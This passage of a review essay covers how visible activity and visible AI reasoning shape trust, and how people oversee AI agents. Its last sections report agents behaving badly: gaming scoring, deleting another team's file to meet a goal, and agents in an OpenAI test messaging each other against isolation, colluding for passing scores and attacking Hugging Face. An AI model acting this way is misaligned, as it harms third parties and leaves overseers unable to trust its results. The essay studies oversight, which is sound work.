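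This is some of the most direct evidence for the view that visible activity serves the overseer's own needs, but the conclusion is still inferred from timing. A company whose shares have fallen will try many things, and its leaders may sincerely believe that people work better together. Profits are also an imprecise measure, since an office rule could substantially improve or harm the work without noticeably changing the profits of a company that size.

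### Choosing, overweighting and designing

In these studies, Ctrip before its first experiment comes closest to choosing activity over results. The company had detailed figures on every employee's calls but still required them to come to the office. Bloom and colleagues asked senior managers why the company hadn't tried home working earlier and found two reasons. First, competitors could copy a successful scheme, so Ctrip would pay the full cost of testing it but keep only part of the benefit. Second, most senior managers had little to gain if the scheme succeeded but risked damaging their careers if it failed. Liang, who owned a large stake and wasn't worried about his career, had to persuade them.

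The second reason supports the argument about self-protection, but it is more about fear of a failed experiment than a wish to watch employees. Ctrip used its measures of results every day and based part of employees' pay on them, while also requiring them to be in the office. Ouchi and Maguire likewise found that close supervision and output measurement were not substitutes for each other. When managers err, they may more often add unnecessary monitoring to good evidence of results than replace that evidence with monitoring.

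The claim that managers overweight visible activity is better supported, but no study clearly demonstrates it. The promotion gap at Ctrip, the consultants' reviews and the face-time experiments, in which managers inferred commitment from late hours, all fit the claim. The hybrid trial found no penalty for working out of managers' sight about one day a week. All of these findings would fit a bias that appears only when people are away most of the time or when a firm openly prizes long hours, but they would also fit explanations that involve no bias, such as remote workers applying for fewer promotions.

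The evidence that organisations design their oversight around activity is the most concrete, because anyone can observe the systems they build. The consulting firm wrote availability into its reviews, and employers bought keystroke trackers within weeks of the first lockdowns. A 2022 *New York Times* investigation, cited by MIT Technology Review, found that eight of the ten largest private employers in the United States track individual workers' productivity. But this tracking often counts results too, such as parcels packed or calls completed. To show that a company prefers activity, researchers would need to know which results it could have measured at similar expense but chose not to.

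## How visible reasoning changes people's judgement of AI answers

Researchers who study offices, as Reid did at the consulting firm, can rarely hold the work constant. In experiments with AI, researchers can show two people identical text in different ways, which comes closer to isolating how visible work affects people's judgement. But participants judge answers to questions rather than supervise an AI agent that acts for them, and most have little to lose if they are wrong.

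### The same answer, streamed or shown at once

Chatbots usually stream their answers, displaying the text as the model produces it. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) draws on an accidental test of how this display affects people's judgement of the answers. The test took place on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors type a question and two unnamed models answer side by side. Visitors can vote for one answer or declare a tie before the site reveals which models they were comparing.

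In March 2026 the site began storing answers to save money. If a model had recently answered the same opening question, the software chose at random whether to ask the model again or replay a stored answer. The developers meant replays to look like ordinary streaming, but a bug shortened the pauses. The median replay took 0.3 seconds, while the median fresh answer to the same set of questions took 4.3 seconds.

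Among answers to the same question, those replayed from storage all at once were 25.8 percentage points less likely to win a decisive vote (one that was not a tie) than fresh answers that unfolded on screen. Whether an answer was fresh or replayed did not depend on who was asking, and the two kinds were almost the same length. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also found 265 stored texts that had received decisive votes in both forms. These texts won 57% of those votes when they unfolded on screen and 29% when they appeared at once. This second comparison is less strictly random than the first, but it rules out differences in wording as the cause.

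Voters could also tick reasons for their choice. When a text appeared at once, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. Leaving out questions whose answers depend on the date barely changed the penalty, so outdated stored answers probably explain little of it. This is about as clear a case of visibility bias as the research offers, because the voters could see all of the finished work.

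Part of the penalty came from the contrast with a neighbouring answer that was still being written. When both answers were fresh, visitors gave a thumbs-up to 5.6% of individual answers. The rate for a replay was 3.0 percentage points lower beside a fresh answer, and still 1.4 points lower beside another replay. Evidence for the effort heuristic was also stronger when people judged two paintings side by side than when they judged a single poem.

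Waiting longer for an answer did not detectably improve its vote. In 324,029 conversations where both answers streamed, Chen, Zhu and Zheng used days when a model's provider was congested to separate the effect of slow delivery from that of long or difficult answers. Their 95% confidence interval for the effect of doubling the wait ranges from a loss of 5.4 points in the vote to a gain of 1.4. Buell and Norton's travel customers likewise valued seeing the search but disliked the delay. On the French site, doubling the wait also made visitors about 1.3 points less likely to ask a second question.

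The votes can't show why streaming helps. Readers may take unfolding text as a sign of work, as the labour illusion would suggest, or they may find it easier to follow than a block that fills the screen. The penalty was 48 points for answers longer than 1,500 characters and 19 for those under 300, which fits either explanation, though a formal test did not confirm that the penalty grows with length. Chen, Zhu and Zheng propose showing everyone the same text on the same schedule and telling half of them that software sets the pace, regardless of how much work the model did. This should weaken the benefit of streaming if people are rewarding effort, but not if they are rewarding readability.

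It is also unclear how far the result extends to harder questions. The draw covered only questions that several visitors had asked in the same words, such as what the capital of France is, and ten of these accounted for 62% of the answers. Unlike streaming, a reasoning trace adds to what the reader eventually sees, and someone who trusts an answer more after reading a good argument for it may be right to do so.

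### Explanations with nothing in them

Researchers can test whether an explanation's content matters by giving people one that explains nothing. The idea goes back to the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people will accept such an explanation, which psychologists call placebic, when the request is small. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues applied this to a program that recommended food. Some participants got a real explanation, some a placebic one and some none, and the placebic explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. But with only 30 participants in three groups, the experiment was too small to show that the two kinds of explanation are equivalent.

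In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age at which to claim an American state pension. During practice, a third received explanations that taught them something about the rules, a third received explanations that added no new information, and the rest received none. Everyone then took a test without help. The informative explanations led to smaller errors than the uninformative ones, which helped no more than having no explanation, but participants found both kinds equally satisfying.

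Weak explanations can also reduce trust in an AI. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to tell winning Eurovision songs from losing ones with an AI's help. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none, and participants tended to favour their own intuitions. An explanation therefore probably has to seem plausible to raise trust, as those from modern language models usually do.

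### When people know something the AI does not

A plausible explanation is risky when the reader has good reason to reject it. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings for education, experience and personality fit. A formula that gave most weight to fit determined whether hiring the candidate was correct. Participants studied ten past decisions to work out what mattered. For each new candidate, they made a decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned money for each decision they got right.

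In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI saw only education and experience. In the next 20, participants could also see personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI could not. The AI might therefore recommend someone with an excellent record who the participant knew was a bad fit.

One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. A second group saw one line of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and a third group saw three lines of reasoning.

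| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Final decisions that agreed with the AI, same information** | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| **Final decisions that agreed with the AI, participant knew more** | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| **Gain in accuracy when participants knew more (percentage points)** | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All three groups relied on the AI less once they had information it lacked, and all three became more accurate. But those who saw reasoning reduced their reliance less and gained less from the extra information. The AI had no access to the most important rating, so its reasoning contained no information about it. The length of the reasoning made little difference, which counts against the idea that people simply reward the amount of visible work.

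Chen, Gao and Liang call the rise in agreement an increase in trust, although agreement strictly measures reliance. The rise is also small, at about one decision in 25. Seeing the reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first 20 rounds, when following the AI was a good idea. The gain in accuracy may therefore be smaller partly because accuracy started higher, and not only because participants failed to use the new information. The agreement figures for the later rounds don't have this problem, so they are the stronger evidence that participants gave visible reasoning too much weight.

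### More trust but no better answers

Participants in other experiments had no private information and had to decide how far to believe an AI that was often wrong. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) asked 559 people to solve ten logic problems of the kind used in American law school admissions. The AI answered five correctly. One group saw only its answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and a third saw a full reasoning trace before each answer.

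The reasoning summaries raised average trust from 3.61 to 3.83 on a five-point scale, but participants solved an average of 6.11 problems with them and 6.18 without, a difference well within chance. Both groups guessed they had solved about eight. People also found the AI more interesting and exciting when it showed its reasoning. Those who enjoyed it more overestimated their scores more, and once Fernandes and colleagues controlled for enjoyment, trust no longer predicted overestimation. The researchers suspect that people take a smooth, pleasant exchange as a sign that they are doing well. However, participants rated the AI only after finishing the problems, so those who believed they had done well may have enjoyed it more for that reason.

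People who saw full traces solved only 5.46 problems, although their trust was about as high as that of the summary group. This group also used a different model, so the length of the traces may not be the cause. The other two groups used GPT-5, which shows only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers gave the third group gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model that shows its full reasoning. They chose problems on which the two models scored equally, but participants could also ask follow-up questions, which the smaller model may have answered less well. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the final answer. Any of these differences could explain the lower score, whereas the comparison between summaries and answers alone used the same model throughout.

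The written comments suggest that people used the traces in different ways. About 35% of those who saw full traces mainly took their answers from the AI, with little checking, and about 21% worked out their own answer and compared it. Another 10%, including one who asked the AI to "dumb it down", found the traces a burden.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) looked separately at right and wrong answers. They gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems from a very competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could follow the problems but not solve them. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

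| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. In their data, however, people shown full traces accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones, so overall accuracy rose from 54% to 60%. The results for the one-sided argument fit their conclusion better, since people accepted more answers, both right and wrong. People shown both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, but each group had only 25 people and made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance.

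Participants also rated how well each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the reasoning trace 56.5% of the time. But a different model had written the argument afterwards, so it could not have recorded how the first model reached its answer. Participants were rewarding explanations that were easy to follow, and had no way of judging whether those explanations matched the AI's actual reasoning.

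The traces that participants did not find helpful may have been more useful for judging answers. When participants found a trace helpful, they judged the answer correct 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgements were right. When they did not, they judged the answer correct only 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgements were right. Their dissatisfaction seems to have partly reflected the quality of the answer, which a tidier explanation might have hidden.

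### When people do catch mistakes

Readers respond to the content of a reasoning trace as well as its presence. In *Seeing the Reasoning* (2026), Sun, Wei and colleagues gave 68 people six factual questions each, with an AI's answer and its reasoning. Half of the traces contained a planted mistake. People accepted 94% of answers when the reasoning was correct and 86% when it contained a mistake, and their trust in the information fell from 4.09 to 3.81 out of 5.

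This is evidence that people read the reasoning, but not that reading it helped them. In the published example, the AI correctly says that Miami is not on the US West Coast, but its flawed reasoning first places the city in California. Someone who rejected the answer because of that mistake would have rejected a correct answer. The experiment also had no group that saw only answers, so we can't tell from it whether showing the reasoning raised trust.

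A single sentence at the end, unrelated to whether the reasoning was right, had an effect at least as large as the mistake did. People accepted 96% of the AI's answers when it added that it was very certain of its thinking, and 84% when it added that it was hesitant. Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between showing the reasoning at once, after a delay or at the press of a button, but with 22 or 23 people in each group, they could have missed quite a large difference.

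How often people notice a mistake depends on its kind. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one moral scenario each, in a picture and text, with an AI's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error, people said yes for 69% of the chains of reasoning that contradicted themselves and 66% of those that invented details, but for only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also said yes for about 16% of chains with no planted error. Trust fell sharply after contradictions but only slightly after omissions.

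People's trust very closely followed whether they agreed with the verdict, which Park and colleagues treat as a sign that people neglect the reasoning. On a moral question this may not be a mistake, because a person has few better ways to test an AI's judgement than to compare it with their own. Confident wording made people less likely to notice errors, which is harder to defend. It did not raise their trust, whereas a statement of certainty had done so in the experiment with factual questions.

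The layout of the reasoning may also affect how well people spot mistakes. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats, including plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller problems. Fifty people looked for planted mistakes in short solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems. With plain steps, they found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly flagged 7.7% of sound solutions. When a plan came first, they found the faulty step 57.1% of the time and wrongly flagged 19.2% of sound solutions.

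The detection rates for plain steps are high, partly because of the study's design. Each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, some with a mistake and some without, so they could find a mistake by comparing versions. Each rate also comes from fewer than 50 judgements.

The largest reported benefit of step-by-step explanations comes from *LLM4Trust* (2026), in which 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about evaluating trust. Their accuracy was 29% higher with a language model's explanations than without them. But if the explanations usually pointed to the right answer, the volunteers could have improved by following them, without catching any errors.

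The tasks differ in how well the reasoning lets people check the answer, which may explain much of this. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, whose work Lim and colleagues cite, argue that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. A reader can redo a short sum or notice that step four contradicts step two. The exam candidates could follow the physics but often could not tell whether it was right, and they could not check a step that was missing. In the hiring experiment, the reasoning could be sound about education and experience and still lead to the wrong candidate.

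Most of these experiments also asked people to look for mistakes or judge whether an answer was right. Ordinary users get no such instruction and may want to get on with something else, so they probably catch fewer mistakes than the participants did.

### What people would choose to look at

This evidence concerns how visible work affects trust and reliance once people have seen it. No experiment gave people a choice between reading the reasoning and checking the result, so the experiments can't show that people prefer evidence of activity. Palod and colleagues deliberately picked problems that participants could not check. Visitors to compar:IA were free to look up the capital of France, but the site's records don't show whether they did.

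Lim and colleagues come closest, because they asked people which format they preferred. The format with a plan came first with 13 votes out of 50, but plain steps and smaller problems got 11 each, so the lead is too small to show much of a preference. This weakens the point Lim and colleagues emphasise, that the favourite was bad for finding mistakes. When asked which format made errors easiest to locate, people most often chose smaller problems. They did find 90.5% of the faulty steps with that format, though it also produced the most false alarms. Every format presented the AI's own answer or reasoning, and none offered an independent check.

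Sources are closer to evidence of results, because a reader can use them to check a claim without relying on the AI's account. Palod and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they do little to support an answer, presumably because many readers notice a source without opening it.

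Making the evidence easier to inspect does not guarantee that people will act on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that breaks an AI's answers about research papers into separate claims and shows the evidence for each. In a writing task, 26 participants trusted the AI less with this tool than with an ordinary interface, but they did not rely on the AI's text significantly less, possibly because they had limited time and learning to use the tool left less of it for editing.

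## How people supervise AI agents that act for them

Participants in the experiments on AI answers had only text to judge. An AI agent also changes something, such as a shopping basket, a spreadsheet or a program, so its overseer can inspect the change as well as the trace. The museum and aquarium examples came from studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, which come closest to testing how people use such traces and how much the traces help.

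### Mistakes in a long trace

In the first of three studies, twelve employees of a large technology company gave Magentic-UI three tasks to run at the same time. They could edit its plan, take over the browser or try again. The researchers then checked whether the employee and the agent together had reached a correct result.

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the basket | 1 of 9 |
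| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Work out the saving from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The one failure with the pizza came from a participant who had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three added items and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. Checking the basket would have revealed the mistake.

The aquarium mistakes were harder to see. Of the six participants whose agent had guessed the youth price, only three noticed the mistake, and none of those three worked out the right total. The error rates may reflect how easily a person could see that the result was wrong, though some tasks were also harder for the agent.

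Four of the twelve participants concentrated on the final result, and several looked into the trace only when something in the output seemed wrong. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another saw that the agent had found five of six recipes and called this "probably good enough", which is a reasonable standard for a list of appetisers. Nine found the trace too long, repetitive or hard to follow.

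### Three summaries of the agent's work

The second study tested whether a shorter display would help. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct. They used three displays:

- The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The Citation display gave a short written justification, with links to screenshots.
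- The Specification left out the order of events. It listed what the answer had to satisfy, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

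The Flowchart, which emphasized the process most, did worst at revealing errors. A flowchart shows that a step took place but can hide what went wrong in it. Half of the participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the process seemed reasonable, and one of them added that they might have done the same.

But participants also cited a reasonable process when they accepted correct answers, and they found some errors by noticing a missing or unexpected step. The process gave them some information about whether an answer was correct, though less than they thought.

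The ranking of the displays is less certain. Each display came with its own tasks, so the Flowchart may have had the hardest ones. The percentages for wrong answers are based on only 23 judgements per display, of which 9, 12 and 15 were correct. People also spent about a third longer with the Specification, and the extra time may have helped as much as the layout.

The Specification was organised around the result, but it did not provide outcome evidence either, because the researchers wrote it from the agent's trace. If the trace wrongly recorded that the agent had met a requirement, the Specification showed a tick. It worked partly by sending people back to the original trace, which they consulted eight times with the Specification, four times with the Flowchart and twice with the Citation display.

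Participants did not especially like seeing the process, either. On average, they ranked the Flowchart below the other two summaries and the full trace last. But the eight people who also ranked the displays by usefulness for checking put the full trace first because of its detail.

### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the Specification with the full trace, so that clicking a requirement or assumption led to the relevant step. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

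The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation and corrects for small samples. They treated 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
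| Confidence when people missed an error (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from judgments of right answers, two of which people had rejected with the ordinary trace. People who missed errors were more confident with the new display, perhaps because they saw a column of green ticks.

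Samples of twelve are enough to discover what kinds of mistakes people make and how they explain them, and to establish that people familiar with AI agents can make these mistakes. They are too small to estimate how common the mistakes are or to measure the effect of a display precisely. The interval for accuracy ranges from a moderate loss to a large gain, and the interval for time includes zero. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero and is based on 22 judgements from at most twelve people.

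Many participants got outcome evidence by doing the task themselves in the browser, which may have narrowed the difference between the displays. Several said that in everyday life they would want a quicker check, especially when little was at stake. People also tended to check whatever was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

### Taking part in the work

People may struggle to supervise an agent because they get involved only after it has finished. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* that people should take part while the agent works. They built PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel that pauses whenever it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause it shows the formula, the cells involved and a reason for the change. The user can ask a question, correct that step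 alone or try an alternative without losing the original.

The argument is strongest where a mistake is easier to see in the process than in the result. For example, a faulty formula might fill 500 cells with plausible numbers. A user who sees the formula when the agent applies it can check one line instead of 500 cells. Sabouri and colleagues think this lets people "trust selectively" and focus on the steps that matter most.

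Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, each completed one five-part task with PISTA and another with a simpler version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

| Measure | PISTA | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Parts completed correctly | 53% | 50% |
| Problems found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Relevant points when explaining what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |

People understood the agent's work better with PISTA, a statistically significant difference. They also felt more in control. Their instructions for correcting a step averaged 13 words, while new prompts to the simpler version averaged 28. The evidence that they did better work is much weaker. They completed about the same share of each task. The researchers gave no significance test for the number of problems found, and that count includes some problems the tool itself detected. But the study had only 16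 people, so it could easily have missed a worthwhile improvement.

Participants said they trusted PISTA more. According to Sabouri and colleagues, this was because they had been present while it worked, "not because it was more accurate". Trust that rises without a gain in accuracy may be a sign of visibility bias. But participants may have trusted the simpler version too little, in which case PISTA brought their trust closer to what the agent deserved. To find out whether participants trusted selectively, researchers would need to compare participants' trust in correct steps with their trust in faulty ones.

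One participant said that because they trusted PISTA more, they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Taking part can therefore improve people's understanding while also making them check less carefully.

### When the tests pass

Programmers can often get evidence of results easily by running the finished program. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well 36 people used this evidence. Each person completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's program was correct in two tasks and visibly failed an automatic check in another two. In the remaining two, it passed the check but had a silent defect, such as breaking a stated requirement.

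Participants knew the check covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run their own examples or question the agent. They still missed 43 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who found a defect were hardly more confident than people who missed one.

These participants relied too much on a measure that covered only part of the job, which is the problem Holmström and Milgrom described for teachers and test scores. They were not simply impressed by visible activity, because a passed check is evidence about the result. Replacing a trace with a test helps only with the faults the test can detect.

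Seeing a failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small and come from different tasks, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Overall, people caught 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. By then they had seen the results of their first three solutions, which may have helped, but practice may have helped too.

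The study also shows how hard it is to judge an overseer by visible activity, since the amount of typing and mouse movement did not distinguish careful checking from careless checking. On tasks where participants fixed the silent defect, they spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have spent some of that time waiting for the agent, but people also have to stop typing to read code or think about it. An employer who monitored keystrokes could easily have mistaken careless participants for careful ones.

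### Wanting the last word

People may want to see what an agent is going to do before it acts, even if they expect to be happy with the result. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to carry out five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. One task was to draft and send an email to a professor. The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first.

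The students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting on a five-point scale. The average was 4.65 for the email task and no more than 2.85 for any other. It was 2.40 for checking which version of an assignment to submit, although a mistake there could have affected their grade. All 20 students said the missing confirmation step was the riskiest part of the email task, and most thought the email itself was adequate or good.

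This partly fits the view that overseers value control for its own sake, but nobody can take back a sent email, so a preview is also the last chance to prevent a mistake. One student, who had told the agent to send the message, explained that they might have wanted to add or remove context. In the assignment task, by contrast, students could still check the file before submitting it. The email also received the lowest success rating, 3.70 out of 5, so doubts about its quality may explain some of the demand for approval.

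### Checking agents in everyday work

People supervising their own projects know more about the task and care more about the result. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) observed ten researchers who study how cells are arranged in tissue. The researchers analysed their own images with Claude Science, a research tool from the AI company Anthropic.

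The observers recorded 104 glances at the agent's work, 75 close inspections and 22 repeat inspections, so just over half of the inspections were glances. These figures count inspections, not how long they lasted, and an expert may need only a glance to see that an image is wrong.

The scientists consulted images on 101 occasions, the agent's explanations on 50 and its code on 31. All ten said that an explanation and code would not be enough to make them trust a result they couldn't see. Four opened their data or results in a separate image viewer. One of them needed 24 minutes to get a working view after the first attempt failed. Another suspected a mistake, compared the output with the original image and found that the agent had been right.

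These scientists looked for evidence of results even when it was hard to get, which counts against a general preference for watching the work. However, two researchers attended each session, and their presence may have encouraged more checking than usual. The study also did not test whether the scientists' judgements were correct. At least one judgement seems to have been wrong. A scientist thought some unusually large cells were natural for the tissue, but they came from the agent's unsuitable method.

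Interviews suggest that people are less careful when they are busy. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped or gave up on the agent's displayed reasoning because it took too much time or attention. One often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed twelve regular AI users before their experiment. One described spot-checking a few functions and carrying on without reading the rest of the code. Another said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

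Reading an agent's trace takes effort. In *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026), six people used screen recordings and a written list of steps to look for the faults in three failed attempts by web agents. They spent about 15 minutes on this, although they already knew that all three had failed.

People supervise agents by steering them as well as by checking their work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports, from interviews with 17 experienced developers, that the developers began to control agents before giving them a task. The developers then revised the agent's plan or suggested a solution to steer it away from likely problems. A developer who has done this well may need to look less closely later, so the time people spend reading traces is an incomplete measure of oversight.

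### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent carry out every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops), and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

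Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. If experienced users had stopped paying attention, they would presumably have interrupted less.

There are other explanations. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that, by default, the agent asks permission for every command and file change. Some people may have disliked this from the start but taken a while to change the setting. Once they have changed it, they can't stop the agent by refusing permission, so they have to interrupt it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. And people who reach 750 sessions may be the ones who trusted the agent more from the beginning.

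The two figures also cannot show a move from activity evidence to outcome evidence. Someone who interrupts an agent is usually reacting to its activity, since the final result does not exist yet. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical information or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user wanted to take the next step personally, for example by testing the program. This pattern fits people who have stopped approving every step and now watch for signs of trouble. They may also test the finished program more often than new users do, but neither figure would record it.

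Such a change is easier in software, because people can run a program and compare it with an earlier version. Anthropic acknowledges that users may change more slowly, or differently, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Auto mode will make approval figures harder to interpret, because a separate program reviews each action for possible harm before the agent takes it. A user who no longer approves each action may have stopped checking or handed part of the checking to software.

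Looking less can also be sensible. Suppose reading a trace takes five minutes and catches half of all errors, and each missed error wastes an hour. Reading then saves time only if the agent gets more than one task in six wrong (5 / (0.5 × 60)). If a test also takes five minutes but catches 90% of errors, it saves time when the agent gets more than about one task in 11 wrong. As agents improve, people should therefore stop reading traces before they stop testing results.

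Users learn how reliable an agent is partly from the errors they notice. If an agent gets one task in five wrong but the user notices only half of these errors, it will seem to get one in ten wrong. The user will then stop reading traces too early, although testing will still seem worthwhile. Better agents may make this worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies an old finding about automation to AI agents: the more capable a system is, the harder it is for a person to intervene reliably.

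The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is the best available test of whether experienced users of AI agents are better overseers. Participants with more experience of agents were no better at catching silent defects. Skill in Python seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern suggests that knowing the work matters more than experience in delegating it.

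## How well an AI agent's visible work reveals what it did

An overseer who stops reading an agent's traces can miss a great deal, because the agent can reach a good result by cheating or by causing damage that the result doesn't show. But a trace can leave out why the agent acted as it did, and an agent's closing report leaves out most of what it did.

### Good results reached by bad means

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent did this by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Anyone who measured only the free space would have called the job a success, but anyone who read the log would have seen the deletion.

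The example comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should not. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The worst of the 20 models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%.

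Reading traces is therefore much more useful for some agents than for others. Someone who read every trace from GPT-6.2 Astra to catch cheating would find about one case in 125 runs, if it cheated as often in their work as it did in the tests. The rate in their work may differ, because Gray Swan's researchers wrote the test scenarios themselves.

Cheating can also distort measurements of what AI systems can do. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity puzzles and audited the trace of every attempt. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating such as looking up a published solution. Cheating therefore inflated the pass rate by more than half. Increasingly severe warnings not to cheat reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Earlier audits of similar tests found much less cheating, including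 one by the US standards agency NIST that found it in 0.3% of logs, so the rate depends heavily on the models and the test.

Whether such a shortcut matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. A company locked out of its own file may not care whether the agent worked out the password or found it in an old email, but the difference matters a great deal to a researcher testing whether the agent can break the password protection. In that case, the measured result is only part of what the overseer wants, as with the teacher bonuses that Holmström and Milgrom studied.

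Some harm also can't be undone, so evidence that arrives with the result comes too late to prevent it. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. A language model rated 121 of them as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Users do report such harm, but the collection can't show how common it is, because nobody has verified the reports and people are more likely to post about a disaster than about routine use.

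### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software through a known flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to investigate, and reported its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

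OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they began working together to get passing scores anyway. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR thinks their main aim was to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal the answers.

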